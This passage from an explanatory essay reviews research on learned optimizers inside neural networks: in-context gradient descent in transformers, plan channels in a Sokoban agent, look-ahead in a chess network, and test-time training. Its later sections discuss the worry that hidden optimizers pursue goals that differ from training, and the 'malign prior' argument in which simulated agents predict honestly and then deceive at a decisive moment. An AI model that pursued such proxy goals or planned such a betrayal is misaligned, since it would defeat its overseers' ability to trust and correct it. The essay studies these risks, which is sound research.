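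The ten-layer thermometer network, in which every layer takes one gradient step toward half the reading, partly passes Flint's test. If the reading is 2 and someone overwrites the guess with 5 after the fifth layer, the remaining layers bring it back to 1.125. The network that multiplies the reading once has no intermediate guess to overwrite. The test therefore distinguishes two networks with identical outputs, but it doesn't identify the objective.

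The worry about hidden optimizers depends on three claims that are easy to confuse: that a network has learned an algorithm that improves an answer step by step, that researchers have identified the algorithm's target, and that this target differs from what training rewarded. The evidence for each claim is weaker than for the one before it.

### Networks that fit a model as they read

The most precise evidence for a learned algorithm comes from in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in the prompt while their weights stay the same. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, proposed that training had installed an optimizer that does this, and tested the idea on artificial sequences. In the simplest task, every sequence follows a hidden linear rule,

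sₜ₊₁ = W sₜ

where each state s is a list of numbers and W is a matrix that the network never receives. Training rewards only the prediction of the next state. To predict well on a new sequence, the network has to work out the rule from the states so far. A natural score for a guess Φ is its squared error on the steps already seen:

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sₜ₊₁ − Φ sₜ‖²

Suppose the states are single numbers and the sequence so far is 8, 4, 2. The two known steps are 8 → 4 and 4 → 2. At Φ = 0 the slope of L is −(4 × 8 + 2 × 4) = −40, so one gradient step of size 0.01 moves Φ to 0.4. The prediction for the next state is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, not far from the right answer, 1.

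A transformer can get the same 0.8 without storing Φ anywhere. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier positions, can take what followed each earlier state, weight it by the product of that earlier state and the current one, and add up the results: 0.01 × (4 × 8 × 2 + 2 × 4 × 2) = 0.8. This is the gradient calculation with its multiplications in a different order. (It uses linear attention, which omits the usual step that turns the weights into percentages.)

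Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one such layer can take a gradient step, then checked whether training finds this solution. Training a single layer produced almost exactly this solution. The test error converged to that of one gradient step with the best step size and starting guess, and the trained weights showed the predicted pattern.

Deeper networks were harder to interpret. In each attention head of a six-layer network, a formula with 16 parameters reproduced what 3,200 trained parameters did, but the formula's meaning was unclear. The researchers used probes, which are linear models trained to read a quantity off a network's activations. The next state became easier to read from one layer to the next, as expected if the layers gradually improve a prediction. A rescaled version of the input, which a faster form of gradient descent needs, also became easier to read.

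The results carried over to standard transformers. As the sequences got longer, the errors of a three-layer and a seven-layer transformer fell almost exactly as they did for three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm. The match is more convincing because von Oswald and colleagues had tuned that algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the transformers. For deep networks, though, the evidence consists of error curves and probes, not a full account of the weights. Some caution is warranted because the small XOR network passed the tests for two incompatible algorithms.

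### How far the result extends

Even in a single layer, training doesn't always produce gradient descent. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, analyzed one linear attention layer whose starting weights follow a simple diagonal pattern. If the coordinates of the first state are independent and have mean zero and finite moments, training converges to a layer that performs one step of gradient descent. They proved that without a condition of this kind, the trained layer generally does something else.

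The learned optimizer can also work poorly. When the first state comes from a standard normal distribution, the trained layer performs gradient descent but doesn't recover the true rule. The one-number example suggests this happens because one fixed step size can't suit sequences of different magnitudes. A step size of 0.01 worked well for 8, 4, 2, but on 4, 2, 1, which follows the same rule, the slope is only −10 and Φ reaches 0.1 instead of 0.5.

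Researchers disagree about whether ordinary language models learn from prompts in this way. The main rival explanation is the induction head, a two-layer circuit that finds earlier inputs similar to the current one and predicts whatever followed them. On the artificial sequences, this method gets worse as the states get longer, because a long list of random numbers rarely has a close match earlier in the sequence. Fitting a linear rule remains almost as accurate, which favors the optimization explanation for those tasks. In text, however, words and phrases recur exactly, so copying what came next is often a good guess.

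Earlier research had found that in-context learning in language models improves at about the time the first half of this circuit forms. Von Oswald and colleagues argue that this half, which joins each token to the one before it, is also the first step of their optimizer, where it assembles the pairs to be fitted, so the timing fits both accounts. Zheng and colleagues list other explanations, including inference about a hidden topic and a form of kernel regression, which averages past outcomes weighted by similarity. Von Oswald and colleagues limit their explanation to the settings they studied. Their experiments show that transformers can learn to optimize when the task rewards it, but they do not show that a chatbot does so when it copies the format of three examples.

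### A written solver with learned targets

If transformers need several layers to approximate a least-squares fit, engineers can save them the trouble. Von Oswald and colleagues designed a mesa-layer that finds the exact minimum of

½ Σ ‖vₜ − Φ kₜ‖² + ‖Φ‖²/(2λ)

where the last term keeps Φ from growing too large. People wrote this formula and the procedure that solves it. Training supplies the keys k and the values v, which are learned transformations of the tokens, and so it determines what the layer fits to what. If k is the current state, v is the next one and the last term is negligible, the layer finds Φ = 0.5 for both 8, 4, 2 and 4, 2, 1.

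A network with one ordinary attention layer and one mesa-layer was the strongest model in the 2023 tests, outperforming transformers with seven layers. Its ordinary layer had learned to join consecutive states, which prepares the data and leaves the fitting to the mesa-layer. The displacement claim predicts roughly this result when a built-in solver does the same work as a learned one. But this was an easy test of the claim, because a single ordinary layer has little capacity to implement an optimizer of several steps.

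*MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) scaled the idea up to language models with a billion parameters. The model solves each fitting problem with conjugate gradient, a standard iterative method, and gives recent text more weight when that helps. Its average prediction error matched that of a transformer with the same overall design. On tests of recalling information from the prompt, it scored 41.8%, slightly above the best of the other recurrent models (40.5%) but well below the transformer (52.3%).

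The solver normally took 30 steps. When it could stop as soon as its error fell below a set tolerance, it took about nine on average, with no loss in quality. In every layer, the fitting problems of one or two attention heads became harder as the text got longer, while those of the other heads stayed easy.

The MesaNet paper states that training discovers the objectives but not the optimizers, which makes the system a large working example of what Hubinger and colleagues call hard-coded optimization. Engineers know where to find each objective and can print its keys and values. They still have to work out what the fit between those learned keys and values contributes to the next word, which is as hard as interpreting any other activations.

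### Plans in a Sokoban player

Fitting a line to past data is a form of optimization that few people fear. Planning is closer to the original worry, and the best-studied case is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The network, called a DRC, has three recurrent layers that run three times before each move, and carries its internal state from one move to the next. It learned by trial and error, without built-in search or a separate world model. It solves more puzzles when it gets extra time before the first move, which suggests planning but doesn't prove it.

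Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require a planning network to form plans, evaluate them by their predicted consequences and act on them. They trained probes to predict, from the activations at each square, the direction from which the player will next enter it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that received the board itself. The predictions, drawn as arrows, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the player had to stand still for five moves, the routes became more accurate with each round of computation.

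To test whether the network acts on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route. They then added the probes' directions to the activations, marking the short route as unused and the start of the long one as the path to take. They counted an intervention as successful if the player solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they repeated the test with random directions.

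| Layer changed | Player rerouted | Random baseline | Box rerouted | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The baselines for rerouting the player varied a great deal between random directions, but the gap is still large. This is strong evidence that the plans guide behavior. The experiment isn't Flint's test, because the researchers suppressed the short route at every move, so the network had no chance to recover its original plan. The evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker, mostly examples in which it formed an obvious route and then replaced it, apparently because the route was blocked.

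Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained much of the missing mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They studied a network of the same design and found that it stores its plan in a form people can read without probes. Each channel holds one number per square, and some channels stand for a direction of movement. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means a box there will go right. Wiping the memory of the 59 channels that hold plans lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the 37 others lowered it by 10.5%. Wiping 37 plan channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%.

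A plan grows through the weights between these channels. Some weights start short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets. Others extend each piece square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with a bias toward continuing straight. Walls produce negative numbers, which the same weights carry back along a path, erasing it so another route can replace it. If two routes compete for one box, the channel with the higher number suppresses the other.

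Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main parts in four other networks trained from different random starts. They also used their account to get the network to solve a 40 × 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They did this by multiplying the extension weights by 1.4, which stabilized longer paths.

They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment, and therefore that such systems exist. The case for a learned search is very good, because the network has competing candidates and a step that chooses among them. Whether it has an "explicitly represented" objective is more debatable. The numbers in the path channels behave somewhat like estimates of how good each move is, but the preferences behind them lie partly in the weights that extend and compare paths. Nobody could change this network's goal by replacing one part, as an engineer could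 by replacing LeCun's task cost.

### Look-ahead next to a built-in search

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that, like AlphaGo, combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. With one pass per position, the network still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

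The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the correct move, then copied activations from the changed position into the network's calculation for the original, one square at a time. If the activations at a square hold information that the answer depends on, replacing them should make the network less confident in the original position's correct move.

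One of the most important squares was where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's activations in one middle layer lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the first move's destination and the square the researchers had changed, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

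Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often moves information from the landing square of the second move to that of the first. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting a single number in this head to zero lowered the log-odds by over 1.5. A simple probe could read the best second move from the network with 92% accuracy.

This is good evidence that the network takes a future move into account. It is weaker evidence for search, because the experiments looked for traces of the one winning line in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several lines and picks the best. The effects were also smaller in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, so part of the mechanism may be specific to sacrifices. A network that can look ahead may not always act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) says in its full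 title that learned priors override look-ahead in a chess-playing network.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) notes that Leela's network is part of a larger engine based on tree search. The network learned look-ahead even though the engine already had a powerful built-in search. This rules out the strongest version of the displacement claim, that a built-in solver leaves nothing for a learned one to do.

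It is less informative about weaker versions. Engines of this type train the network to predict which moves the search will end up preferring, and looking ahead is an obvious way to do that, so the built-in search gave the network a reason to learn look-ahead. The network's look-ahead also helps the search instead of repeating its work, so the bit-counting model gives no reason to expect displacement here. Still, the network might have learned more look-ahead if it had always played without the search. To find out, researchers would have to train similar networks alongside searches of different strengths and measure the look-ahead in each.

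### Transformer layers as steps down an energy

A separate line of research seems to find optimization in every transformer. *YuriiFormer* (Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2026) treats each attention layer as a gradient step on an energy that depends on how tokens interact, and each layer in between as a step on an energy that depends on each token separately. Under this interpretation, a standard language model performs plain gradient descent. The paper replaces gradient descent with a faster method that uses momentum, and the resulting models predicted text consistently better than the baseline on two datasets.

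Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as Intrinsic Optimizer*, give a similar derivation for several kinds of attention. The equivalence is exact only if the matrix that determines what a token passes on is a fixed multiple of the one that determines which tokens match, but real models learn these matrices separately. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* builds the required sharing into both kinds of layer and finds that such layers can match the performance of ordinary ones at the hundred-million-parameter scale. This doesn't mean that existing models share these weights.

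The energy reading can help engineers design better layers, but it doesn't identify a network's goal. When the weights are tied in the right way, the derivation holds for any weight values, including the random ones a network starts with. An untrained network that produces gibberish therefore descends an energy just as a trained one does, so that energy can't be a goal the network acquired in training.

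The energy also changes from layer to layer, because each layer has its own weights. Suppose one layer moves a number z halfway toward 1 and the next moves it halfway toward 3. Starting from 0, z goes to 0.5 and then to 1.75. Each step lowers its own layer's energy, but the second step raises the first layer's energy, (z − 1)²/2, from 0.125 to 0.28. The network as a whole has no single energy that it lowers throughout. Zimin and colleagues say they don't view transformers as consistently minimizing or maximizing a fixed energy. Ren and colleagues call the energy "merely an interpretation" of the implicit objective.

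Even a fixed energy over internal states would differ from a goal in the worrying sense, because it would determine which activations the network settles into, whereas such a goal concerns what happens outside the network. The in-context learning experiments provide much stronger evidence of a real target. Their objective, the prediction error on earlier states, appears only after training, and it correctly predicted how the networks' errors would fall with longer sequences.

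### How far the learned targets depart from training

The in-context optimizers are one clear case of a learned target that fits a new task badly. Von Oswald and colleagues trained networks on sequences with a hidden rule, then tested them on a different kind of problem, a list of examples in which each input is followed by its label. The networks improved with more examples, so the learned optimizer was useful outside its training task. But it still optimized for predicting every token from the one before. Given four examples, it fitted the four correct pairs of input and label, plus three false pairs, each matching a label with the unrelated input that followed it.

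The false pairs made the predictions worse, and at first the error rose as examples were added. An ordinary least-squares program fitted to the same pairs showed the same rise, which is good evidence that the problem was the objective and not the solver. Further tuning on the new format reduced the problem. This failure is similar to that of the maze agent that seeks red things instead of doors, but it is harmless.

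Taufeeque and colleagues report that the values a Sokoban-playing network learned differ from its training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so a route with four extra steps should be worth 0.4 less, but the values in the network's path channels don't reflect length at all. The network still usually takes the shorter route, because paths grow only a few squares in each round of computation and the shorter one tends to connect first. The researchers exploited this to get the network to take the longer of two routes.

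They describe the difference as benign. It is also weak evidence for a different goal, because the way the paths grow makes up for most of what the values leave out. But it is a useful warning about inferring a network's goals from its internals. Someone who found only the path values would predict that the network ignores route length, and would usually be wrong.

Researchers have evidence of an algorithm in the chess network but haven't identified its target. A network that predicts which move a search would prefer and one that looks for winning moves would agree on nearly every puzzle. None of these studies found a network working against what its training rewarded, but they cover small networks with narrow tasks, where such a conflict would be unlikely. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

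### Why training might not favor search

Some researchers doubt that training usually produces search. But one argument in the 2019 paper for expecting it is that a search procedure with a simple objective can be a much shorter description of good behavior than a long list of responses, and training seems to favor simple solutions.

Critics answer that short programs can take a lot of computation to run. Perhaps the shortest program for sorting a list is one that shuffles it until it happens to be in order, which for ten different numbers takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is limited. Gradient descent, however, adjusts a network with a fixed number of layers and a fixed amount of arithmetic per layer, and a shorter description brings little benefit when all the weights are already there. Computation used to examine bad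 candidates could instead be used to produce a better direct response. On this view, trained networks should work more like elaborate thermostats, which respond directly to their input, than like chess programs, which search through possible moves.

Part of the disagreement is over what "search" means. A few steps of gradient descent hardly qualify if search means going through many candidates one by one. They do qualify if it means any general method that takes in a problem and returns a good solution, and so would a network that relied mostly on learned rules of thumb and searched only a little.

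The Sokoban network supports a position in between. It extends many partial paths at once and carries them over to the next move, rather than listing complete plans and scoring them in turn, which would be infeasible with nine layers of computation between moves. The limit on computation seems to have shaped the search without preventing it. The search also explains only part of what the network can do, since in earlier tests, seeing the first position ten times before moving raised the share of puzzles solved by only 4.7%. Looped models and models that write out their reasoning have looser limits on computation, so the critics' argument is weaker for them.

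If the critics are right, an explicitly planned betrayal is less likely. Demski points out that a controller without internal search would not plan one, but could still push hard in a bad direction. The argument from length still applies, and with more force when somebody deliberately searches for short programs and gives each one plenty of time to run.

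## Can the solution that an explicit search finds be an optimizer itself?

Training a neural network is explicit optimization, as is searching for short programs. Gradient descent searches over the network's weights to reduce an objective, called the loss, which often takes only a few lines of code and usually stays fixed throughout the run. Engineers can recompute the loss after every update and check that it falls. Yet Hubinger and colleagues feared that this process would produce hidden optimizers.

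An explicit solver and a known objective therefore don't prevent a search from finding a solution that is itself an optimizer. If LeCun's planner is safer than training in this respect, the most likely reason is that it searches for a sequence of actions, whereas training searches for weights, which can encode an algorithm.

The loss doesn't determine which algorithm the weights encode, because it depends only on the network's outputs. The two thermometer networks, one with ten gradient steps and one with a single multiplication, always give the same outputs and so have the same loss. Even a perfect minimizer could return either. Which one gradient descent finds depends on the architecture, the starting weights, and what Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, and half of a search algorithm may not reduce the loss, so training may never build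 the rest. This gives some protection against learned optimizers, but only because gradient descent is a weak solver, and one that could jump to any set of weights would not face this obstacle.

### From a few numbers to a whole network

Some searches change only a few numbers, which a fixed decoder turns into an answer. Ten numbers that can each take 256 values hold 80 bits in total, too few to encode much of an algorithm. But if the decoder is a language model that writes code, one setting of the ten numbers might produce a chess program. The search can return only what the decoder can already produce, so the safety of the search depends mostly on the decoder.

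A full prediction, such as an image or a temperature for every hour of the week, is data. It doesn't run, so it can't search for anything. Text is a borderline case because it can contain code or instructions that someone later carries out.

A plan that lists 100 motor commands in advance involves no decisions while the robot executes it. It can still start an optimizer if one of its steps is to launch a program or train a network. A plan that includes instructions for different circumstances is a program.

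A program can contain any algorithm, including a search with its own objective. Selecting for short programs makes this more likely, as Hubinger and colleagues illustrate with a single long maze. Suppose the route passes 100,000 junctions with two exits each and follows no pattern. Writing out the turns takes 100,000 bits, while a path-finding program of 500 characters takes about 4,000 bits. A search for the shortest program would return a path-finder that can solve other mazes, even though the task contained only one. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to make this less likely, because it favors answers worked out in advance.

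A network's weights can also encode a search, as the Sokoban player's do, but people can't read weights the way they read source code. The architecture limits what the weights can encode. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a tabular model, which stores a separate answer for every input, can never be an optimizer.

### Training a network on one problem

Developers used to search over weights only before releasing a system. Test-time training also does so afterwards. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) describes the basic idea, which is that each test input defines its own learning problem. The system takes a trained network, trains it further on a task built from the input, and uses the result to answer that input. (In that paper the task is itself learned, so a person doesn't always write the objective.)

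The halving network has one weight, 0.5, which is too high for the less accurate thermometer. Gradient descent on the energy can adjust this weight instead of the answer, and it settles at the correct value, 0.25. A single weight can't contain an optimizer, but current systems adjust far more weights.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) applies the method to open research problems. Its system, TTT-Discover, trains the language model gpt-oss-120b on one problem at a time by reinforcement learning. At each step, the system picks eight earlier solutions, favoring those that scored well or led to better ones, and the model makes 64 attempts to improve on each. A program scores all 512 attempts, and one gradient update then adjusts a relatively small set of weights added to the model. A run has 50 steps, or 25,600 attempts, and costs around $500.

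Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward. TTT-Discover needs only one excellent solution, so for each starting solution it raises

J = log(average of e^(βR))

where R is an attempt's reward and β determines how much the best attempts count. Suppose one version of the model always scores 1, while another scores 2 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average, 1 against 0.2. With β at 5, J is 5 for the first and about 7.7 for the second, so training favors the version that occasionally does very well. The system adjusts β as it goes and adds a penalty for moving away from the original model.

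The table compares the results with the best human results and with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model with frozen weights. The first three rows are bounds on mathematical constants. TriMul is a matrix operation used in protein-structure prediction, and the last row is a programming contest on production scheduling.

| Problem | Better | Best human | Frozen weights | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
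| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an H100 chip (microseconds) | Lower | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder contest 58 (millions of points) | Higher | 847.7 | 772.4 | 848.4 |

TTT-Discover beat the best human result on all five, but not on another chip-programming task. An earlier AI system, AlphaEvolve, had done slightly better than TTT-Discover on the second inequality, with 0.9610.

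### What the reward settles

The reward determines which solution the system returns. For the mathematical problems, it also determines whether the solution is valid, because anyone can check the solution by evaluating a function. The new bound on Erdős's problem comes from a step function with 600 pieces, which is just a list of numbers.

The reward doesn't determine how the adapted network computes, or what it would do with a different problem. Fifty updates to a small set of added weights seem unlikely to build a search algorithm from scratch, but they could strengthen one the network already has. Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured the quality of the solutions, so their results don't show whether either happened.

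The adapted network is only a means to a good solution, and nobody has to deploy it. If people delete it after the run, only its behavior during the run matters. That behavior matters because the system has to execute the code the network writes to score it, for up to ten minutes per attempt on the mathematical problems.

Many of the programs the network wrote are themselves optimizers. For Erdős's problem, one combines gradient descent with random hill climbing and simulated annealing, a search that accepts some bad moves early on to avoid getting stuck. That program's objective is the bound, so it matches the reward. The contest program also uses simulated annealing, but it chooses which actions to consider with a simple formula that estimates how much future production an upgrade will create. The reward was the contest score, and no person supplied the formula. The explicit search thus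 returned an optimizer guided partly by a proxy, which is the structure that Hubinger and colleagues worried about. The proxy is harmless here because the program only schedules simulated apple production, and anyone can find the formula by reading the code. A network with a similar proxy in its weights would be much harder to check.

### Agents inside a prior

Even exact Bayesian inference raises a related problem. In the thermometer problem, each hypothesis is a number, but if the hypotheses are programs, some of them may simulate agents, and those agents could shape their program's predictions for their own purposes. Paul Christiano made this argument in 2016, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) sets it out in detail.

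The Solomonoff prior gives every program a weight proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the program's length in bits. To predict the next bit of a sequence, the predictor discards every program that got an earlier bit wrong and averages the predictions of the rest by weight. If only two programs remain, a 10-bit one that predicts 0 and a 13-bit one that predicts 1, the first has eight times the weight of the second, and the probability of 0 is 8/9. The weight doesn't depend on running time, so a short program keeps its full weight even if it runs for a trillion years.

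The argument assumes that some short programs simulate universes where intelligent life evolves. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. He estimates 16 bytes for the rules, a starting pattern and a way of reading out bits, and considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range. This is a guess, since nobody has found a starting pattern that small that leads to intelligence. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, adds that the agents probably have to evolve fairly early, because pointing to a very late moment may take too many bits. Xu answers that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

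The agents must also work out that somebody in another universe may be using this prior, and care enough about influencing those predictions to spend computing power on it. Wyeth suspects that caring about this would be a philosophical mistake. Another objection is that the influence of groups with opposite aims would cancel out. Xu answers that the simplest such universe may have most of the weight, and that one universe with interested agents is enough.

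Agents that want influence must also control the bits that the program reads out, perhaps the state of one cell at regular intervals. They may arrive too late to control the simplest places to read from, or be unable to change a cell fast enough, so their program could need a more complicated read-out. But a program that simulates our universe and reads out what the predictor observes needs a complicated read-out too, and the agents' program only has to be as short as other programs that predict equally well.

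Much therefore depends on how the two programs compare in length. The agents' program has to describe an extra universe, but it may need fewer bits to locate the observer. Picking out one cubic meter in the observable universe takes about 268 bits. If the agents simulate only observers who make important decisions, and there are, say, 10²⁰ of those, picking one takes about 66 bits, which saves about 200. If describing the extra universe takes 16 bytes, as Xu has it, the agents' program would be shorter by more than 70 bits and would dominate the prediction. If it takes 100 bytes, their program would be longer by about 600 bits and would have almost no effect on the prediction. The honest program might also save bits by searching only inhabited planets, though it would then need a definition of life. Wyeth compares the same quantities and finds it unclear which is larger.

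Finally, the agents have to predict accurately until a decision they care about comes up, then give a false prediction that nobody can correct in time. One objection is that a program that switches from honest to dishonest must be longer than one that stays honest. Xu replies that the program doesn't need to include the switch, because the agents it simulates would think of the strategy themselves.

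A mathematical guarantee limits how often this can happen. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, a Solomonoff predictor becomes accurate after enough observations, provided that a computable process generates them. Its total extra error, measured in bits, can't exceed roughly the length of the program that generates the observations. If that program has 1,000 bits, and each bad mistake assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to what actually happens, each mistake adds about 10 bits of error, so the predictor can make about 100 of them. The guarantee doesn't limit when these mistakes occur, so it is much less reassuring for a decision that people can make only once than for weather forecasts. It also doesn't cover a world whose behavior depends on the predictor's own output, because the predictor isn't computable.

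### Limits on compute and on hypotheses

No real system can run this predictor. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that the prior is uncomputable, though computable approximations exist. A commenter on Wyeth's essay suggests considering only programs below a certain length and running time, and says a similar limit on errors still holds. This cutoff would exclude programs that simulate whole universes, including ours.

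The remaining programs predict well by taking shortcuts. Another commenter replied that one of these might be an efficient learning algorithm with goals of its own, which could wait arbitrarily long before making a false prediction. The limit on total errors would not exclude it. Computing limits may therefore rule out the simulated civilizations without resolving the original worry about learned optimizers. A prior that penalizes running time has a similar weakness if a fast program can reason about such agents without simulating them. A reader commenting on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* doubted that this is possible.

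Designers can also choose a different prior. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* notes that program lengths depend on the programming language, so different languages give different predictions. A language in which our physics is short to describe would give the honest hypothesis more weight. Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff induction* that every prior expresses assumptions that have no absolute justification, so none is universal. If so, designers don't have to include every program.

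Wyeth used to reject the argument and now thinks it has no obvious logical flaw. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts, so it gives odd explanations of its situation too much weight. Wyeth still guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, contends that a more general argument works without the Solomonoff prior. For systems that people can build, the strongest and simplest part of the argument is that a class of hypotheses that includes every program includes programs that optimize.

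### What a narrower search gives up

Leaving those programs out can also leave out the correct explanation. The thermometer's hypotheses contain no agents, but none of them allows for a broken thermometer either. Suppose the true value is 0 and the instrument is stuck at 2. After 99 readings, the posterior has a mean of 1.98 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so nearly all the probability is close to the wrong value, and more readings concentrate it further. A broader class of hypotheses could include the fault.

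Freezing a network's weights can also lead to worse solutions. In one set of TriMul runs, TTT-Discover's best program took 1,203 microseconds. When the system still reused earlier solutions but didn't train the model, its best program took 2,061 microseconds, slower than the best human program. On Erdős's problem, by contrast, independent attempts with frozen weights beat both the best human bound and AlphaEvolve's.

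One compromise is to train fewer weights. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to suggest changes in plain language, while a larger frozen model writes the code. On a task of packing irregular pieces, this scored 91.89, compared with 84.85 when the small model was frozen too. With gpt-oss-120b as the frozen model, it scored 83.19, almost as high as the 83.72 TTT-Discover reached by training gpt-oss-120b itself, and cost about $120 instead of $283. Part of the saving came from making far fewer attempts. The small model could still contain an optimizer, but it can affect the solution only through suggestions that people can read.

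Sometimes a narrower result is just as useful. Once the program for Erdős's problem has found its 600-piece function, people can keep the function and delete the program. In the contest, a list of finished schedules would be useless, because the organizers test each entry on cases its author has never seen. A table of answers for every possible case would contain no hidden optimizer, but even for a 10 × 10 grid of black and white squares it would need about 10³⁰ entries. A program or a network can handle new cases without such a table, and one way is to search for an answer to each case as it comes up.
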